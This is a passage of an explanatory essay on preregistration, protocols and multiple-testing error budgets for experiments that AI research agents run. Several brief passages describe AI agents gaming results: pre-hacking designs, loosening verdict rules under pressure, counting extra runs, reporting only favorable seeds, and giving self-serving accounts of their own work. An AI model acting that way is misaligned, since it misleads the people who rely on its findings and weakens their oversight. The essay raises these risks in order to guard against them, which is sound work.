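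| Kaplan and Irvin, heart trials | 8% | 57% | Primary outcome |
| Scheel and colleagues, registered reports only | 44% | 96% | First hypothesis tested |
| Schäfer and Schwarz, both kinds of preregistration | 64% | 79% | First result on the key question |
| Van den Akker and colleagues, no registered reports | 69% | 68% | Planned hypotheses in one group, nearly all results in the other |

The gaps are largest where the comparison concerns a single main result and smallest where it covers many. We would expect this if researchers mostly search for a good headline result, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Another reason ordinary preregistration shows weak effects may be that researchers often don't follow their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) found only two studies out of 27 with no deviations.

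### Registration with and without a detailed plan

In economics, registration can be studied separately from planning, because the American Economic Association's registry requires only a few basic facts about an experiment and makes the pre-analysis plan optional. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, 44 with a pre-analysis plan and 39 without.

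Their main method, a caliper test, looks at results close to the significance threshold. A result is significant at the 5% level if its z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If researchers adjust their analyses until their results are significant, too many z-statistics will fall just above 1.96 in absolute value and too few just below. Among results near the threshold, the significant share was only two percentage points lower in preregistered articles than in others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Significant results were also about 1.65 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones, with or without preregistration.

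Among the preregistered articles, however, those with a pre-analysis plan had a share of just-significant results about ten percentage points lower than those without. The preference for publishing significant results was also weaker with a plan, at 1.38 times compared with 2.09 times without one.

This finding, which supporters of detailed plans tend to quote, needs careful interpretation. Brodeur and colleagues had not planned this part of the analysis and label it exploratory. The difference appeared at the 5% threshold but not at the 10% one. More importantly, they report in a footnote that trials with a plan did no better on the caliper test than unregistered trials. The gap may therefore come partly from unusually poor behaviour among researchers who registered without a plan, perhaps to satisfy a journal, and does not necessarily mean that plans improved anyone's analysis. Brodeur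 and colleagues also warn that the pattern might not last if journals made plans compulsory, since researchers who write them voluntarily may differ from those who would write them only because they had to.

The result on bare registration makes sense given what the entries contained. About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles used an outcome that the registration did not mention. Some entries named an outcome as broad as "health outcomes", which dozens of measures could satisfy, so they showed that the study existed but hardly restricted the analysis.

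### The retraction of a paper on good practice

In 2023 Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* a replication rate of 86% for 16 new findings. Four laboratories had spent six years discovering and replicating the findings with what UC Santa Barbara, home to one of the laboratories, called gold-standard practices, including preregistration and large samples. *Registered report: Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration* (2023) cited the project as evidence that preregistration, along with other practices, can drastically increase replication. But the laboratories had used all the practices together, so even at face value the project couldn't show what preregistration contributed.

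The journal retracted the paper in 2024 after an investigation that two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, had prompted and that took more than seven months, according to Jessica (2024) in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), cites a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the article had stated that these were preregistered. The team also selected outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data", according to the notice.

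The retraction shows that the word "preregistered" means little if nobody compares the registration with the paper. Many of the individual experiments had plans, but the analysis behind the headline claim did not. The journal still published that claim, and other researchers relied on it. An AI agent that runs many registered experiments and then writes an unregistered summary of them could make the same mistake. The retraction does not show that the 16 findings were false or that preregistration does harm.

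### Objections to preregistration in general

*Psychological Science Needs to Re-orient from a Data Primacy*, a comment on the retraction, argues that psychology should put theory first. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, the philosopher Mariusz Maziarz summarises a similar argument by Szollosi and colleagues, that a result's credibility comes from how well a theory explains the phenomenon, and that correct statistical testing can't provide such an explanation. Daniël Lakens, a defender of preregistration, replies that a plan lets other people judge whether a test could really have shown the prediction to be wrong. Mark Rubin, a critic, answers that a plan does this only if researchers follow it.

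Theory and planning do different jobs, as the earlier formula shows. Among positive results, the share that are true is

pw / (pw + (1 − p)α)

A good theory raises p, the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and a plan keeps the real false-positive rate (α) near its nominal value. With 80% power and α at 5%, 64% of positive results are true if one hypothesis in ten is true, and 94% if half are. Even with a plan, many positive results will therefore be false in a field that tests wild guesses. A good theory can't make up for unrestricted searching either. Maziarz notes that in the simulation by Simmons and colleagues, five common kinds of flexibility raised the false-positive rate from 5% to over 60%. At 60%, only about 63% of positive results would be true, even if half of the hypotheses were true and the studies never missed a real effect.

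Maziarz's own objection is that researchers can game even a perfect plan. Journals reward surprising results, and small changes in design often change the result. A team can therefore look at the published literature, choose a design likely to contradict it, and preregister that design, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". Even if every paper followed its plan exactly, the literature could fill up with well-conducted studies that contradict each other.

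Pre-hacking is a serious problem for research agents, which can read the literature and try out designs faster than any team of people. In Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring, for example, different settings gave opposite results, so someone who knew this in advance could register the settings that gave the result they wanted. Vaccaro proposes registering a set of models, prompts and settings, with a rule for combining the results. That works if the set is a fair sample of reasonable designs, which a person other than the researcher would have to judge. Pre-hacking does less damage when a claim is narrow, because the result may still be true of the specific prompt and model tested.

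The main practical objection to preregistration is probably the effort it takes. Amaral, Carneiro and colleagues (2026), in *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?*, accept that it can make research more credible. They note that uptake in the life sciences remains low, and ask whether the format could fit biologists' needs better. A survey cited in *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that preregistration could make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers recommended it overall. In the comparison by van den Akker and colleagues, preregistered studies spent no longer in review than other studies, so the common fear of delay at that stage seems unfounded, and they received slightly more citations.

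Duflo, Banerjee and colleagues draw on their own field experiments in economics to give the most detailed account of the drawbacks of committing in advance (*In Praise of Moderation*, 2020). A full plan has to cover every way the study might turn out, most of which will never happen. Researchers often have to write it in the hectic weeks before launch, when they could be testing their survey questions or checking the randomisation. Over several years, participants drop out, governments change and better statistical methods appear. If readers then discount every analysis outside the plan, researchers may avoid complicated experiments or ignore what they learn along the way.

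Duflo and colleagues conclude that the basic fields in the registry are usually enough, though Brodeur and colleagues later found that registration alone made no visible difference. Duflo and colleagues also say that more detail is worthwhile when researchers could measure the main outcome in several ways, when they are interested in subgroups, or when someone involved has a stake in the result. Much of the work people give to research agents meets at least one of these conditions.

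The drawbacks of committing in advance are also different for agents. An agent can draft a long plan in minutes, and an outside event such as an election is unlikely to disrupt a computing experiment that finishes the same afternoon. The remaining drawbacks are that a person has to spend time reading the plan and that a strict plan might discourage discoveries.

In *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, Conway (2026) accepted that preregistration can play a small but important part in quality control, though he found the evidence supporters had sent him too thin to make it central to psychology. He also argued that the replication crisis is largely a manufactured panic, and that without a crisis the movement has no reason to exist.

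Conway is right that the direct evidence is thin, but his case on the crisis is weaker. A large project retested social science findings, and only about half held up (Dolan 2026, *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*). The number of failures does depend on how failure is defined. *Evaluation of replication success* (2026) reanalyses 274 replications and concludes that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm verdict. Methods that combined the two and corrected for bias found evidence of an effect in 59% to 81% of the pairs. But the combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals, which suggests that the original studies had exaggerated their effects. Researchers therefore have a problem worth solving, even if "crisis" is too strong a word.

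Good evidence would be much easier to get with agents than with people. Researchers could give the same task to several hundred agents, require a plan from a random half, and use data with a known answer to count the false findings in each group.

### When an experiment costs a dollar

The objection by John Horton and colleagues concerns experiments in which language models stand in for people. As Vaccaro presents their argument, preregistration works for traditional experiments because the expense limits how many versions a researcher can try, and that limit disappears when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that a plan must then supply the restraint that expense used to supply. She compares such experiments with meta-analyses, which pool existing studies. Redoing a meta-analysis costs almost nothing, yet researchers widely endorse registering them because there are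 so many possible choices of studies, outcomes and analyses to search through.

Suppose an effect does not exist, and a researcher repeatedly registers a plan and runs the experiment with new data until a result is significant at the 5% level. On average, the first "preregistered" success comes on the twentieth attempt. Reaching it would take $20 and ten minutes at Horton's prices, but 40 years with a two-year rat study. A single plan for a cheap experiment is therefore much weaker evidence than a single plan for an expensive one, as Horton's argument implies. But readers won't be misled if they can see the other 19 registrations, so the solution is to record every attempt. Dropping plans altogether would only make it easier to mislead readers.

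A researcher might instead try many specifications in private and register just the one that succeeded. If the confirming run collects new data, a result that arose by chance has only a 5% chance of succeeding again, so the plan still provides a fair test as long as the researcher runs it only once. If the confirming run reanalyses a fixed dataset, the registered specification will give exactly the same result every time, so a plan written after the search is worthless.

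Horton's side must assume that readers will rerun the experiment and also try reasonable variations. Vaccaro doubts that reviewers with tight deadlines will do this. Rerunning also requires the model to stay available and unchanged, but companies sometimes change a model's behavior without changing its name. The assumption is most plausible for a simple claim about a public model that many people want to check, and least plausible for an internal result that a company will act on next week.

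Vaccaro and those who agree with her must assume that the plan came before the runs it covers, or that researchers disclose their pilot runs honestly. Her template asks how many prompts and models researchers tried before writing the plan. She admits that a dishonest researcher can lie, but argues that putting a false statement on record makes deception riskier. This argument is weaker for an agent, which has no career to put at risk, unless a person signs the statement or the software keeps a complete log.

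Vaccaro has the better case wherever readers can't or won't repeat the work. When runs take little time and money, it is easier to search for a favorable result, but also easier to confirm one with new data. Horton's objection is still a good reason not to require a plan for every run, since a researcher who makes 200 quick trials in an afternoon would spend more time writing plans than doing research.

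### When to require a plan

The evidence supports letting agents search without a plan as long as everyone labels the results exploratory. It also supports requiring a plan when someone will rely on a result for a decision or publish it as an established claim.

For example, an agent might try 200 ways of training a model and find that method 137 looks best. It doesn't need a plan for this, but it does need to record that it tried 200. If the team then wants to announce that method 137 beats the standard one, or to spend money on it, the agent should write a plan for a new comparison before running it. The plan should be more detailed than a registry entry and name the data, the measure, the number of runs and the result that would count as failure. The plan needs the most detail in the situations that Duflo and colleagues describe, especially when the person who launched the agent wants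 a particular answer.

Sometimes no new data exist, as when the agent has already searched an entire historical dataset. The result can still be published as an exploratory finding, along with the number of specifications the agent tried.

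## Writing a protocol that an agent can be held to

A plan constrains an agent only if someone can later tell whether the agent kept to it. "We will compare method 137 with the standard method" is too vague to check, because dozens of experiments would fit it. GLP has listed what a protocol must contain since 1978. The FDA wrote the list for animal studies, but most of it also applies well to computing experiments.

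### The contents of a GLP protocol

The list is in section 58.120 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 58.120). The left column below condenses FDA's twelve items, and the right column suggests counterparts for an experiment in which an agent trains or tests an AI model.

| GLP protocol | Automated experiment |
|---|---|
| 1. Title and purpose | The question, and the decision that depends on the answer |
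| 2. Test and control substances, by name or code number | The new method and the baseline, each with a hash of its code |
| 3. Sponsor and testing facility | The person who launched the agent, the agent's version, and the machines it uses |
| 4. Number, species, strain, age and source of the animals | The number of models and test items, and each model's exact version |
| 5. How to identify the animals | A unique number for every run |
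| 6. Experimental design, including control of bias | How the agent assigns items to each arm, and a grader that can't see which model gave an answer |
| 7. Diet and solvents, with limits on contaminants | Training data, with a limit on overlap with the test items |
| 8. Dose levels, and how and how often to give them | Training settings, such as the learning rate and number of steps |
| 9. Type and frequency of measurements | The measure of success, and when the agent computes it |
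| 10. Records to keep | Raw outputs and a log of every run, including those that crashed |
| 11. Date of the sponsor's approval, and the study director's dated signature | The name of the person who approved the plan, and the date |
| 12. Proposed statistical methods | The test, the threshold, and the treatment of missing data |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file will in practice change the string. It identifies the file as a code number identifies a bottle of test chemical.

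The seventh item is one of the most useful, though it looks irrelevant at first. Feed that contains the test chemical would expose the control animals too, making it harder to detect the chemical's effect. Similarly, training data that contains the test questions lets a model score well from memory. The protocol has to set a limit on either kind of contamination beforehand, because a researcher who discovers it afterwards will be tempted to judge it by whether the result was welcome.

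The log in the tenth item should come from the software that launches the runs, because an agent's own account of what it tried is not an independent record.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, *§ 792.120 Protocol* in the eCFR, also requires proposed start and end dates and a justification for the choice of test system. In a computing experiment, the test system would be the model and the datasets. Requiring a justification might have made it easier to spot that Agent Laboratory tended to pick the first four datasets on a list, although a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any choice.

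For short-term studies, the OECD text lets a laboratory write one general study plan and add a short supplement for each study. This arrangement suits agents well. A team could approve a general plan for, say, all comparisons of training methods, and the agent would fill in a page for each new comparison.

The rule requires the laboratory to name its statistical methods but not to state what result would count as success or failure, which is a serious gap for this purpose. A laboratory could therefore satisfy all twelve items and still decide how to interpret the results after seeing them.

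*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), a step-by-step procedure for planning and preregistering evaluations of AI systems, has evaluators define success at two levels. They first describe the project's purpose and what would count as success for it, then define success for the technical objectives in terms of metrics and their uncertainty. For example, a team might want to know whether to replace the model its customers use, and its technical criterion might be a lower failure rate on a particular set of tasks. Writing down both makes it easier to notice when meeting the technical criterion would not settle whether to replace the model.

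### What agents add to the list

Vaccaro wrote her preregistration template for experiments in which AI models are the subjects, but most of its fields are just as necessary when an agent runs the experiment. These fields cover choices that hardly exist in animal studies and that take seconds to change.

The template requires the exact version of each model, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than just "GPT-4". For a model accessed over the internet, researchers also give the date of access, in case the company later changes the model. For a downloaded model, they give a hash of the file and any quantization (rounding the model's numbers to save memory). They must record every prompt word for word, since small changes in wording or formatting can change the answers. They also record the sampling settings, which control how random each response is, and the limits on response length, waiting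 time and retries.

Even a small technical setting, such as the number of retries, can change a result substantially. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing each item, independently on each attempt. If the agent may resend each failed item once and keep the better answer, the measured failure rate falls to 4%. An agent that did this for the new method but not for the baseline would produce a large, false improvement.

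Exclusions can do similar damage. A model given 1,000 items might get 150 wrong and refuse to answer 50. Its failure rate is 20% if refusals count as failures and 15.8% if the agent drops them. Both rules are defensible, so the plan has to choose one in advance. It also has to fix the parsing rule, which is the code that turns a written response into a score. That rule must cover responses like "B, though C is also arguable".

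Many experiments use a judge model, an AI system that grades the answers of another. Judge models can have biases, such as favoring whichever answer comes first. Vaccaro's template fixes the judge's version and prompt, and what to do if the judge refuses or if several judges disagree. A researcher who changes the judge after seeing the scores has changed how the experiment measures its results partway through.

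If the researchers intend to show that a result holds across several models or prompts, they must list every model and prompt beforehand and report the results for each.

The template's questions about pilot runs also cover whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying 15 prompts may be legitimate, but readers will want to know about it because the chosen prompt may have done best by luck. Carro and colleagues put pilot tests after preregistration, and evaluators then document whatever they change. Vaccaro's order, with piloting first, seems more practical for an agent, which may make dozens of small changes during piloting. Recording each as a change to an approved plan would make the important ones hard to find. The pilot history should still come from the run log, for the reason given above.

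Vaccaro's fields limit what a model may use to produce each response. A protocol for an agent must also limit the number of runs and the total computing time for the whole experiment, and specify what happens when a run crashes. If the agent may restart crashed runs freely, it can get extra attempts that nobody counts. A simple rule is that every launch counts toward the limit and a crashed run must restart with the same settings and the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run.

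The plan should also divide the budget between the arms. An agent that tunes a new method 40 times and runs the baseline once, with default settings, will often find that the new method performs better. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is the checklist Britain's AI Security Institute uses when looking for ways to get the best performance out of a model. It includes setting an appropriate baseline and naming a specific type of analysis. The institute's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, partly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

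### Wording that a program can check

A complete plan can still fail if the agent doesn't carry it out. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and public data on 12 years of treatment for an eye disease. In nine runs the agent wrote and executed its own analysis plan, and in nine others the researchers gave it a plan they had drafted.

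All nine of the agent's own plans chose the right general method, but a better plan did not lead to better code. Two of the best plans produced some of the worst analyses. One specified visual acuity as a continuous variable, but the agent's script treated it as categorical and crashed. The other excluded the number of injections from the regression, but the agent included it anyway. Seven of the nine runs also lost 184 of 5,978 eyes. In six of them, the study traced the loss to a boundary condition in the code that used, in effect, "more than" where the reference analysis used "at least".

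The researchers' own plan mostly fixed the boundary error. But every run that adopted the data structure in that plan also put the injection count into the regression, even though the plan excluded it and explained why. Including it noticeably changed the main estimate in several runs, in one case from about 1.43 to 1.22. The agent seems to have followed instructions to do something more reliably than instructions to leave something out.

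This was a small study of one dataset and one model, and newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, but its advice takes little effort to follow. The study recommends giving exact boundaries, naming the programming language, and avoiding "may", "consider" and "if appropriate". One of the agent's plans stated that injection count "may be used", and the resulting code left the variable out. The study also recommends writing any checks of the statistical model's assumptions into the plan. The agent ran no such checks in the original runs, but it ran one in 17 of 18 later runs when the researchers told it to.

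The best protection is probably to write each commitment so that a program can test it. An exclusion can become a line of code that stops the analysis if the injection count appears in the regression. The sentences on the right below could all go into such a program:

| Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|
| We will test the most promising variant. | Test the variant with the lowest failure rate on the 1,600 development items. If two tie, take the one with the lower run number. |
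| Invalid responses may be excluded. | Count every refusal, every time-out and every response that the parser can't read as a failure. |
| We will use enough items for a reliable estimate. | Score 906 items per arm, once. |
| The method works if the results are encouraging. | Claim an improvement only if the variant's failure rate is lower and the two-sided p-value is below 0.05. Otherwise report that the test did not show one. |

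Clinical trial regulators are also moving toward structured plans. RQA's *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) Assembly Welcomes New Members and Observers* (2025) reports that the Council, where drug regulators and companies agree on common technical rules, adopted a standard electronic format for trial protocols in November 2025. A fixed format lets software find the primary outcome or the sample size without having to interpret prose.

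A program can only compare the experiment with the plan. A person still has to judge whether the test items resemble the tasks that people care about and whether the baseline is fair.

### A worked example with 40 training variants

Suppose a model fails 20% of a certain kind of task, and an agent has 40 ideas for changing the model's training. The user hopes one of them will lower the failure rate to 15%.

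The agent could test each of the 40 variants against the baseline and announce any success. If no variant works, the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%, which is close to the worst case. A two-sided test at the 5% level splits its false positives between apparent improvements and apparent deteriorations, so each variant has only a 2.5% chance of a false success, and the chance of at least one falls to 64%. If all 40 variants are also compared with a single baseline run, the chance falls to about 29%, because one unlucky baseline score makes every variant look good, so false successes tend to occur together. Even that risk is too high for a claim that a team intends to act on.

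The size of the apparent improvement is misleading too. With 400 test items per variant, the standard error of a 20% failure rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 percentage points. The lowest of 40 independent scores is on average 2.16 standard errors below the true rate. The best of 40 variants that change nothing would therefore show a failure rate of about 15.7%, very close to the rate the user hoped for.

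A plan can avoid this without restricting the search. The agent gets a set of development items and may use them in any way within its computing budget. It can drop weak variants early, combine good ones or look at individual failures. At the end it must name one variant and test it against the baseline on items it has never seen, and only this test counts. If no variant improves on the baseline, luck in development gives the chosen one no advantage on the new items, so the chance of a false improvement is back to 2.5%.

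The number of fresh items follows from the error rates that the team will accept. Write p₁ for the baseline failure rate (0.20), p₂ for the rate the team hopes to detect (0.15) and p̄ for their average (0.175). For a two-sided test at 5% with 80% power, the two constants from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. The number of items per arm is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

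The first term in the brackets is 1.96 × √0.28875 = 1.053, and the second is 0.8416 × √0.2875 = 0.451. The square of their sum is about 2.263. Dividing this by 0.05² gives 905.4, so the plan needs 906 items per arm. This assumes that the two models answer different items. If both answer the same items, the plan should name a paired test, which usually needs fewer.

The plan can state this as a failure count that anyone can check. If the baseline fails 181 of its 906 items, the variant passes with 148 failures or fewer, because at 149 the p-value is just above 0.05. But 148 failures is a rate of 16.3%, so a variant can pass without reaching 15%. If the decision depends on a full five-point reduction, the plan has to make that the criterion, and the test will need many more items.

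The 80% power applies only if the agent has picked a variant that works. Suppose exactly one of the 40 does. With 400 development items per variant, that variant has about a 64% chance of having the lowest failure rate, so the whole procedure finds and confirms it about half the time. With 1,600 items per variant, the agent picks it more than 99% of the time. That requires 64,000 development responses, while the confirmatory test adds 1,812. A team that wants to save money would do better to trim the search, for example by dropping the worst variants after 400 items, than to shrink the final test.

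All of this treats each variant as one fixed model and ignores variation between training runs. Training the same model twice with different random seeds will give two models with somewhat different failure rates. This doesn't matter if the team intends to use the particular model the agent trained, because the test measures that model. But if the claim is that the training method is better, one model per arm gives a sample size of one for each method.

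Suppose failure rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the two methods are equally good, a test with one training run and 906 items per arm will find a significant difference about 28% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Adding items would make this worse, because the test would detect the accidental difference between the two models more reliably. Training each method several times and treating each trained model as one observation solves the problem. In this example, five training runs per arm, with 906 fresh items for each trained model, give slightly more than 80% power. The plan must list the seeds in advance and the result must include all of them, or the agent could try many seeds and report only the favorable ones.

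The 2-point figure is only an illustration, and the team should set the real one from the pilot runs. For large models, five full training runs may cost more than the answer is worth. In that case, the team can test a single model, but it should claim an improvement for that model only.

### Plans that allow for adaptation

Experiments often run into problems that can only be fixed by changing the design. For example, the test items may be so easy that both models get nearly everything right. A plan can allow for this by specifying the change in advance, along with the threshold that triggers it. Vaccaro's template allows such staged plans. In one of her examples, the researchers run a pilot, then add 500 tokens (word fragments) of context if accuracy is below 20%, or switch to harder items from a backup set if it is above 90%.

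Clinical researchers have extensive experience with committing to a protocol in advance. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, covers trials that can change as data come in. Under the draft, researchers must specify beforehand the number and timing of the interim analyses, the kind of change they might make, the rule they expect to use to decide on it, and how they will analyse the results. If the number of patients can change, they must also give a minimum and a maximum. The guideline does not cover changes that researchers think of during the trial. FDA released the text for comment in September 2025 and marked it "not for implementation", so it shows the direction of regulators' thinking but is not yet a rule.

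The guideline distinguishes triggers that depend on which arm is doing better from those that don't, which is useful for agents. In the 40-variant example, the 906 items per arm assumed failure rates of 20% and 15%. If the real rates are 30% and 25%, the same test needs 1,251 items per arm. The plan could require a separate program to compute the combined failure rate after 300 items per arm. If that rate is above 22.5%, the experiment would continue to 1,251 items per arm; otherwise it would stop at 906. Neither the program's output nor the rule shows whether the variant is winning, so this branch gives the agent almost no opportunity to steer the result.

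Triggers that depend on the apparent effect are more dangerous. If the agent tests at the 5% level halfway through, stops if the result is significant, and otherwise tests again at the end, the false-positive rate is about 8.3%. The FDA warns that changing the sample size in response to the estimated effect can more than double the false-positive rate if the analysis ignores the change. Picking the best of several treatments at an interim analysis also exaggerates that treatment's estimated effect on average, as happened with the 40 variants.

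Such a design can still be valid if the plan fixes how the stages will combine. Let Z₁ be the z-statistic from the first half of the planned data and Z₂ the one from the new data collected afterwards. The plan specifies that the final statistic will be

Z = (Z₁ + Z₂) / √2

If there is no effect, Z₂ has the same standard normal distribution whether the agent collects 500 new items or 5,000. Z therefore also has a standard normal distribution, and the usual threshold of 1.96 keeps the false-positive rate at 5%, even if the agent chose the second sample size after looking at Z₁. This method loses some efficiency because 5,000 new items get no more weight than 500 would have.

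Stopping early because a variant looks hopeless is much safer than stopping early because it looks successful, since it can't create a false success. The FDA recommends making such rules non-binding, so that researchers can continue if they have a good reason. An agent can have the same freedom, as long as the threshold for success is set without assuming that the agent will stop.

In a clinical trial, an independent committee usually looks at the interim results and tells the company only what it needs to know. A small program could do this for an agent, holding the scores and returning a single instruction such as "continue to 1,251". With only two possible sample sizes, the agent would learn very little about the scores from that instruction.

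PREP-Eval is looser on this point. Its analysis phase starts with a preliminary look at the data, and evaluators may then adjust the analysis plan if they document and explain any departure from the registered version. But if they looked at the outcome for each model before changing the plan, readers should treat the new analysis as exploratory, however good the explanation.

The number of branches also needs a limit. Ten yes-or-no branches describe up to 1,024 different experiments, so such a plan permits almost anything while appearing precise. The FDA advises keeping adaptations few and simple in confirmatory trials, and running more exploratory trials first if too much remains uncertain. Agents usually have the resources for this extra exploration.

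Simulation can show whether the plan's branches raise its false positive rate. Before the real test, the agent runs the whole plan, branches included, on 10,000 artificial datasets with no effect. About 5% should come out significant, and with that many datasets the estimate is accurate to within about half a percentage point. If 9% come out significant, the plan produces too many false positives, and someone can fix it before the real test. Drug companies routinely run such simulations for complicated designs, and an agent can do it in minutes.

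### Who should draft the plan

Agents are already very good at writing complete plans. In *Agentic T-STROBE*, Xue (2026) built a two-agent system around STROBE, a checklist for reporting observational studies. The agents must meet the checklist's requirements while designing the study. Their protocols scored 98.3% for methodological completeness, compared with 68.3% for 300 peer-reviewed studies.

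The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the system was built to satisfy a checklist and the 300 studies were written for readers. The choice of language model made little difference, with average scores ranging from 97.2% to 99.4% across four models. People working with AI without the built-in requirements averaged only 63.1%. Xue concludes that completeness depends more on the requirements than on the model, and says the system does not replace scientific judgment.

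A complete protocol used to be modest evidence that someone had thought about the experiment, since a person had to consider each item to fill it in. It no longer is, because an agent can justify the sample size, list the exclusions and discuss the limitations of an experiment that makes no sense.

Agents can fill in the model versions, hashes, settings and run limits more accurately than people can, so people needn't write those parts by hand. A person with no stake in the answer should write the verdict rule, because Claude Code's rules loosened under pressure in the experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues. Preferably, that person should write it before reading the agent's draft, since a fluent draft tends to make its choices look natural. The same person should decide what size of effect matters, because whether five percentage points is worth a new training run depends on costs and users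 that the agent may know little about.

The team can also test the draft for ambiguity by giving the plan and the same artificial dataset to two agents that have had no contact with each other, and asking each to carry out the analysis. If the agents reach different verdicts, the plan still leaves an important choice open, and the team can find it by comparing their code. Agreement is weaker evidence that the plan is clear, because separate runs in the same mode often made exactly the same mistake in the eye-disease study. The two agents should therefore at least use different models, and someone should still compare the code with the plan.

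## Setting an error budget when an agent runs thousands of tests

An agent could write a flawless plan for each of 2,000 experiments and follow every plan exactly. If none of the effects exist and each experiment runs one test at the 5% threshold, about 100 tests will still come out significant. Comparing any of those 100 findings with its plan would reveal nothing wrong. Each plan limits the error rate of only one test, so someone also has to limit the number of false positives expected across all 2,000.

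Some of the tested effects are usually real, which makes the false findings harder to spot. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, simulated 2,000 tests in which 10% of the effects were real and each test had a 64% chance of detecting a real one. The 5% threshold then gives about 128 true findings and 90 false ones, so 41% of the findings are false.

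### Dividing the budget among a fixed number of tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 2,000 tests, the threshold for each test becomes 0.05/2,000 = 0.000025. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of one or more false findings stays at or below 5%, however strongly the tests are correlated.

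The shares don't have to be equal. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) allots a combined error rate of at most 0.09 to the tests in its plan. The researchers added four measures while the experiment was running, before anyone had read its results, and gave them another 0.012, for a total of 0.102.

The Bonferroni correction sharply reduces statistical power. In the previous section's example, 906 items per arm gave an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 15%. At a threshold of 0.000025, the same test has about an 8% chance. Restoring the 80% chance would take about 2,950 items per arm.

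An agent that screens 2,000 ideas can often tolerate a few false leads as long as most of its findings hold up. In that case the team can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the standard procedure in 1995, and Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, set it out as follows for N tests and a target rate α:

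1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with αi/N.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is within its limit, and report that result and every one with a smaller p-value.

With 2,000 tests, the limit is 0.000025 for the smallest p-value, the same as Bonferroni, and rises to 0.002 for the 80th smallest. If no effects exist, every finding is false, so keeping the average share of findings that are false to 5% means the agent reports any findings at most 5% of the time.

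The table below applies four rules to Sargsyan's simulated setting. The first and last rows use the simulation's results, and the middle two follow from the same assumptions. LORD is a rule for tests that arrive one at a time.

| Rule | Real effects found, out of 200 | Average number of false findings | False share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold for every test | 128 | 90 | 41% |
| Bonferroni | 41 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
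| Benjamini–Hochberg | 79 | 4 | 4.5% |
| LORD | 58 | 0.6 | 1.1% |

The false discovery rate is an average, and Javanmard and Montanari warn that the actual share of false discoveries can be much higher when there are few findings. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, adds that correcting for multiple tests doesn't stop selected effects from looking larger than they are.

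### Tests that arrive one at a time

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, but an agent usually chooses its next experiment after seeing the last result, and nobody knows in advance how many it will run. One solution is to halve the significance threshold after each test, starting at 0.025. The thresholds then never add up to more than 0.05, but by the tenth test the threshold is only about 0.00005.

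Foster and Stine proposed a better approach in 2008. The agent starts with a small budget, spends some of it on every test and earns more with each discovery. LORD, which stands for "levels based on recent discovery", is Javanmard and Montanari's version of this idea. In the variant that Sargsyan uses, the threshold for test number t is

α_t = γ_t W₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γ_(t − τ)

where α is the target false discovery rate, W₀ is the starting budget, and the sum runs over the test numbers τ of all earlier discoveries. The γ values are a fixed sequence that adds up to no more than 1 and determines how quickly the agent spends the money. Sargsyan's sequence begins 0.0535, 0.0116, 0.0099, 0.0082, 0.0070. With α = 0.05 and W₀ = 0.005, five illustrative p-values give these results:

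| Test | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The first threshold is 0.0535 × 0.005 = 0.00027. The first p-value is below that, so it counts as a discovery and adds 0.045 × 0.0535 = 0.00241 to the next threshold. Without the discovery, the second threshold would have been only 0.00006. The second p-value would pass an ordinary 5% test but fails here. By the third test, the first discovery is two steps back and adds only 0.045 × 0.0116 = 0.00052, so the threshold falls to 0.00057. The third p-value is still below it, so it counts as a second discovery. Both discoveries raise the fourth threshold, with most of the increase coming from the second, and the fifth threshold falls again.

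A short calculation shows why it is safe to allow more testing after a discovery. Since the γ values add up to at most 1, the starting budget contributes at most W₀ to the sum of all the thresholds, and each discovery adds at most α − W₀. After R discoveries, the sum is therefore at most α × R, or α if R is zero. The expected number of false discoveries equals the expected sum of the thresholds used on true nulls. It therefore can't exceed α times the expected number of discoveries, where zero discoveries count as one.

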